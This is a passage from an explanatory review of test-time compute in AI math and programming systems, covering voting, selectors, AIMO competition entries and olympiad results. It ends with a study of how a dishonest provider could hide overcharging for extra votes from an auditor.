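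ProofCouncil does more than count votes, and it combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). It also spent 52 times as much as Astra, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of combining models from that of spending more. A fairer test would spend $1,888 on querying Astra repeatedly and choosing among the resulting proofs. A large budget was not enough by itself, since a system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and made major errors on every problem.

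### A larger model or a better selector

*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) provides some of the best data for comparing voting with using a larger model. It describes a family of NVIDIA mathematics models that can write and run code. The table gives percentage accuracy on 196 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and 975 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

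| Parameters | HMMT, one sample | HMMT, vote of 64 | HMMT, selector | HLE, one sample | HLE, vote of 64 | HLE, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 37.2 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 7 billion | 54.6 | 66.3 | 68.4 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| 14 billion | 58.6 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| 32 billion | 59.7 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 15.7 |

Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's number of parameters, so 64 samples from the smallest model take about three times as much computation as one from the largest, if solutions are equally long. On HMMT, a vote over those 64 samples scored 60.7%, about the same as the largest model's 59.7% with one sample. On the harder HLE questions, the vote scored 6.2% and the largest model 9.2%. The largest model therefore used computation more efficiently on both tests, although a vote over fewer samples might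 have come close on HMMT. The smallest model's single-sample scores are low partly because it failed to finish about 40% of its solutions.

The selector in the table is GenSelect, which has a model read summaries of several solutions and choose the best one. It beat the vote on both tests with all four models, but it used more computation. The team drew 64 solutions, ran GenSelect 64 times on subsets of 16, and took a majority vote over its choices. On HMMT, the gain over the vote was only three to five problems.

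A separate scoring model does not always beat a vote. *GenSelect* (2025) tested selection methods on 256 contest problems, and a reward model with 72 billion parameters did worse than majority voting. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the solutions the reward model had to score and those it was trained on. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) compares voting and best-of-N on the same set of outputs, so both use the same number of generated tokens, but that count leaves out the compute needed to run the scoring model.

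### More attempts under a time limit

In a competition with a time limit, attempts also share a limited amount of computing time. Nitarach's program for the AIMO 3 competition had five hours on a single processor to solve 50 problems, which left about 342 seconds per problem after setup. It ran all attempts at a problem at once. As with PARSCALE's streams, extra attempts add little time only while the processor has spare capacity. After that, each attempt produces fewer tokens before the deadline.

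The table shows the number of problems solved. "Stated accuracy" is the accuracy Nitarach gives for a single attempt. The last column is the score that Condorcet's formula predicts from that accuracy when the correct answer needs more than half the votes to win.

| Model | Attempts | Runs | Average solved | Stated accuracy | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 3 | 28.3 | 0.54 | 28.0 |
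| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 3 | 31.0 | 0.61 | 30.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 1 | 26 | 0.52 | 26.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 21 | 39.3 | 0.69 | 39.4 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 3 | 1 | 23 | 0.47 | 22.8 |

Nitarach argues that the score fell from 31.0 to 26 because each attempt had less time, which lowered its accuracy from 0.61 to 0.52. This is plausible, but the close match between the last column and the actual scores suggests that Nitarach calculated the accuracies from the scores. If so, the lower accuracy is not separate evidence that individual attempts got worse.

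The fall is also uncertain. The three runs with eight attempts solved 35, 28 and 30 problems, and only one run used 32 attempts. Given how much the smaller model's scores varied, a difference of five problems is about 1.4 standard errors. The program's early stopping may also have contributed. If it still stopped at four matching answers when it made 32 attempts, quick attempts had more chances to produce those four answers before slower attempts finished.

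With eight attempts at each problem, gpt-oss-120b solved 8.3 more problems on average than gpt-oss-20b, a far larger difference than any mix of prompts produced. It needs only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token, because it uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token and the smaller model uses 3.6 billion. It mainly needs more memory, since the processor has to store all 117 billion parameters. However, larger models did not always do better. Nemotron-Super uses 12 billion parameters per token and solved only 23 problems, though it had just three attempts at each.

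There is less evidence on whether fewer, longer attempts would have helped the larger model. It solved 36 problems with three attempts, but in a single run that also used a different prompt.

The competition's organisers measured gpt-oss-120b's coverage at about 45.5 of 50 problems (95% confidence interval 43 to 48) with 20 samples per problem. Nitarach's best vote solved 42 and the average vote 39.3, so better selection could add 3.5 problems to the best vote and about 6 to the average. The paper gives the gap from the best vote as six. The average is the better basis for comparison, because the best of 21 runs with this much variation would reach 42 or 43 by luck.

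Even the larger gap may overstate what a perfect selector could gain. Coverage was measured over 20 samples, but the vote used at most eight, so some of the right answers would not have been among them. The coverage figure is also for the competition's private problems, and Nitarach does not say whether the leaderboard scores are for the same set.

### Three competitions and their votes

Nitarach sees a trend across the three AIMO competitions from many votes with weak models to few votes with strong ones, and lists 48, 64 and 8 votes. The figure of 64 is wrong for the second competition's winning entry. The NVIDIA team used 64 samples in its benchmark tests, but its account of the winning entry gives a batch of 16 as an example and reports tests of the final setup with 12 votes. Nitarach also says the entry used GenSelect, which the team says it did not use.

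| Competition | Entry | Attempts per problem | Hardware and time limit | Solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO 1, 2024 | Winner, 7 billion parameters | 48 | One P100 or two T4 processors, 9 hours | 29 |
| AIMO 2, 2025 | Winner, 14 billion parameters | about 12 to 16 | Four L4 processors, 5 hours | 34 |
| AIMO 3, 2026 | Nitarach's, 117 billion parameters | 8 | One H100 processor, 5 hours | 39.3 on average, 42 at best |

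The corrected numbers fall steadily, but the model, hardware and problem difficulty also changed each time, and the last row is not the winner's entry (the top score in AIMO 3 was 46). The table therefore cannot show the effect of the number of votes.

Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* reports that the team's early model, which reasoned only in prose, solved at most 8 of 50 public problems with 32 votes. Training on solutions that contained a single program raised this to 16 with the same number of votes. The final model could write a program, read the result or error message and try again, for up to four rounds. It solved 29 of the private problems with 48 votes. The team found that more votes or more rounds did not help, so most of the progress came from training and running code.

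The AIMO 2 entry generated its votes at a temperature of zero, yet identical prompts still produced substantially different solutions. The team suspected rounding errors, which had many chances to affect the output because the model's solutions averaged about 12,500 tokens in its tests. It chose a temperature of zero because this gave steadier results when there were few votes and made generation slightly faster.

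The program gave each problem 350 seconds, plus up to 210 more saved from earlier problems. It cancelled the remaining attempts once the first four or five agreed, and dropped the last few if they ran much longer than the rest. The team's 7-billion-parameter model did as well as the 14-billion one in the team's own tests, but could not reach a comparable leaderboard score, even with more attempts and longer answers. One possible reason is that the team's later models wrote about 10% more tokens, which took more time, and the benchmark tests had no time limit.

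Competition rankings also reward luck. Nakago (2026), in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, explains that AIMO 3 presented problems in random order and required an answer to each before showing the next. A program could gamble by answering the hardest problems quickly and saving its time for the others. This lowered its average score but made very high scores more likely. In Nakago's example, if 200 entrants gamble, four of them score 45, and a steadier program with a better average has almost no chance of winning. Winning is therefore weak evidence that a method is best for everyday use.

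### Published scores that rest on many attempts

Developers often report results from systems that generate many candidates and may choose among them in ways that have little to do with voting. Proofs, for example, cannot be chosen by counting identical answers. *MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system in which the MiniMax-M3 model writes many proofs, checks and repairs them, and picks one through a tournament. With this system, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 American olympiad, both above the threshold for a human gold medal. These scores are for the whole search, so a user who asks M3 for one proof should not expect the same accuracy.

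Such a score can take an enormous amount of computation. NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), used 4,800 processor-hours and about 2.31 billion tokens for six problems, an average of 385 million tokens per problem. A model graded the proofs during the search, and a separate jury of models then regraded the best ones. The two sets of grades followed each other closely but shared an error, which the paper attributes to a common blind spot in the models. A second layer of model judges can thus repeat the first layer's mistake, just as further votes can.

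With more search, the system found another solution to Problem 6 after 8 hours and 25 minutes, well past the 4.5-hour limit, and the team asked human mathematicians to grade it.

OpenAI also used several models at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest. The Decoder reports that the system was an ensemble of general reasoning models and solved all 12 problems. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. These results do not show that the models voted. Judges test each submitted program and report whether it passes, so repeated submissions are more like best-of-N with an outside verifier than voting.

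A commercial product can make many attempts at a single request without showing them to the user. First Proof lists GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort and counts one query per problem, but that count does not show whether the provider generated one chain of reasoning or several. A high price or a long wait could result in either case, so neither price nor delay is evidence of a hidden vote. Qiu and colleagues cite xAI's developer documentation for an example of a product that runs several agents. Agents that share work and combine their conclusions do not vote independently, and the theory of majority voting does not predict their accuracy.

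These results would be easier to interpret if developers published the accuracy of a single attempt, the number of attempts, the selection method and the total cost. Repeated runs would also help, because a contest result normally comes from only one run.

### Paying for unnecessary votes

A provider that charges for each chain of reasoning earns more by generating more of them. Qiu and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can overcharge even when it publishes a stopping rule and shows the user every vote. The user can check whether the provider stopped as soon as the rule allowed, but the provider can defeat this check by reordering the votes.

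Suppose the provider uses Adaptive-Consistency with a threshold of 0.95, and the first four samples all answer A. Under the rule, the provider should stop. Instead, it secretly draws a fifth sample, which answers B, and places it before the last A, so the user sees A, A, A, B, A. The rule requires more samples at three votes to none, three to one and four to one, so the provider can continue until A leads by six votes to one and charge for at least seven samples instead of four. If the fifth sample had answered A, the provider would have discarded it and charged for four.

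Every vote in the longer list is a real answer from the model, so checking the responses individually doesn't reveal dishonesty. An auditor can look for suspicious orderings by comparing how likely the list is under honest and dishonest behaviour. If the auditor accepts a 10% chance of accusing an honest provider, they flag the provider when the list is at least ten times as likely under dishonest behaviour as under honest behaviour. But the provider can calculate the same ratio and stop adding votes just before it reaches ten.

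Qiu and colleagues simulated this with recorded answers from three models. The table shows how many extra votes per question the audit missed.

| Model | School arithmetic, mean (median) | AIME, mean (median) | GPQA, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 (0) | 101.0 (5) | 22.8 (0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0 (0) | 82.0 (3) | 18.2 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.1 (0) | 69.6 (3) | 1.0 (0) |

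The means are much higher than the medians because a few questions allowed hundreds or thousands of extra votes. On most of these, the model's leading answers were almost equally common, so dissenting votes kept arriving. A stricter or looser audit made little difference.

The simulation shows that such overcharging is possible, but gives no evidence that any provider does it. The audit examined one question at a time, whereas an auditor could combine the evidence that regular overcharging would leave across many questions. For open-weight models, secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could confirm that the provider ran the computation as promised, but this is harder when the provider keeps the model's details secret. A user can also avoid the problem by buying a fixed number of votes, but then loses the savings from early stopping.
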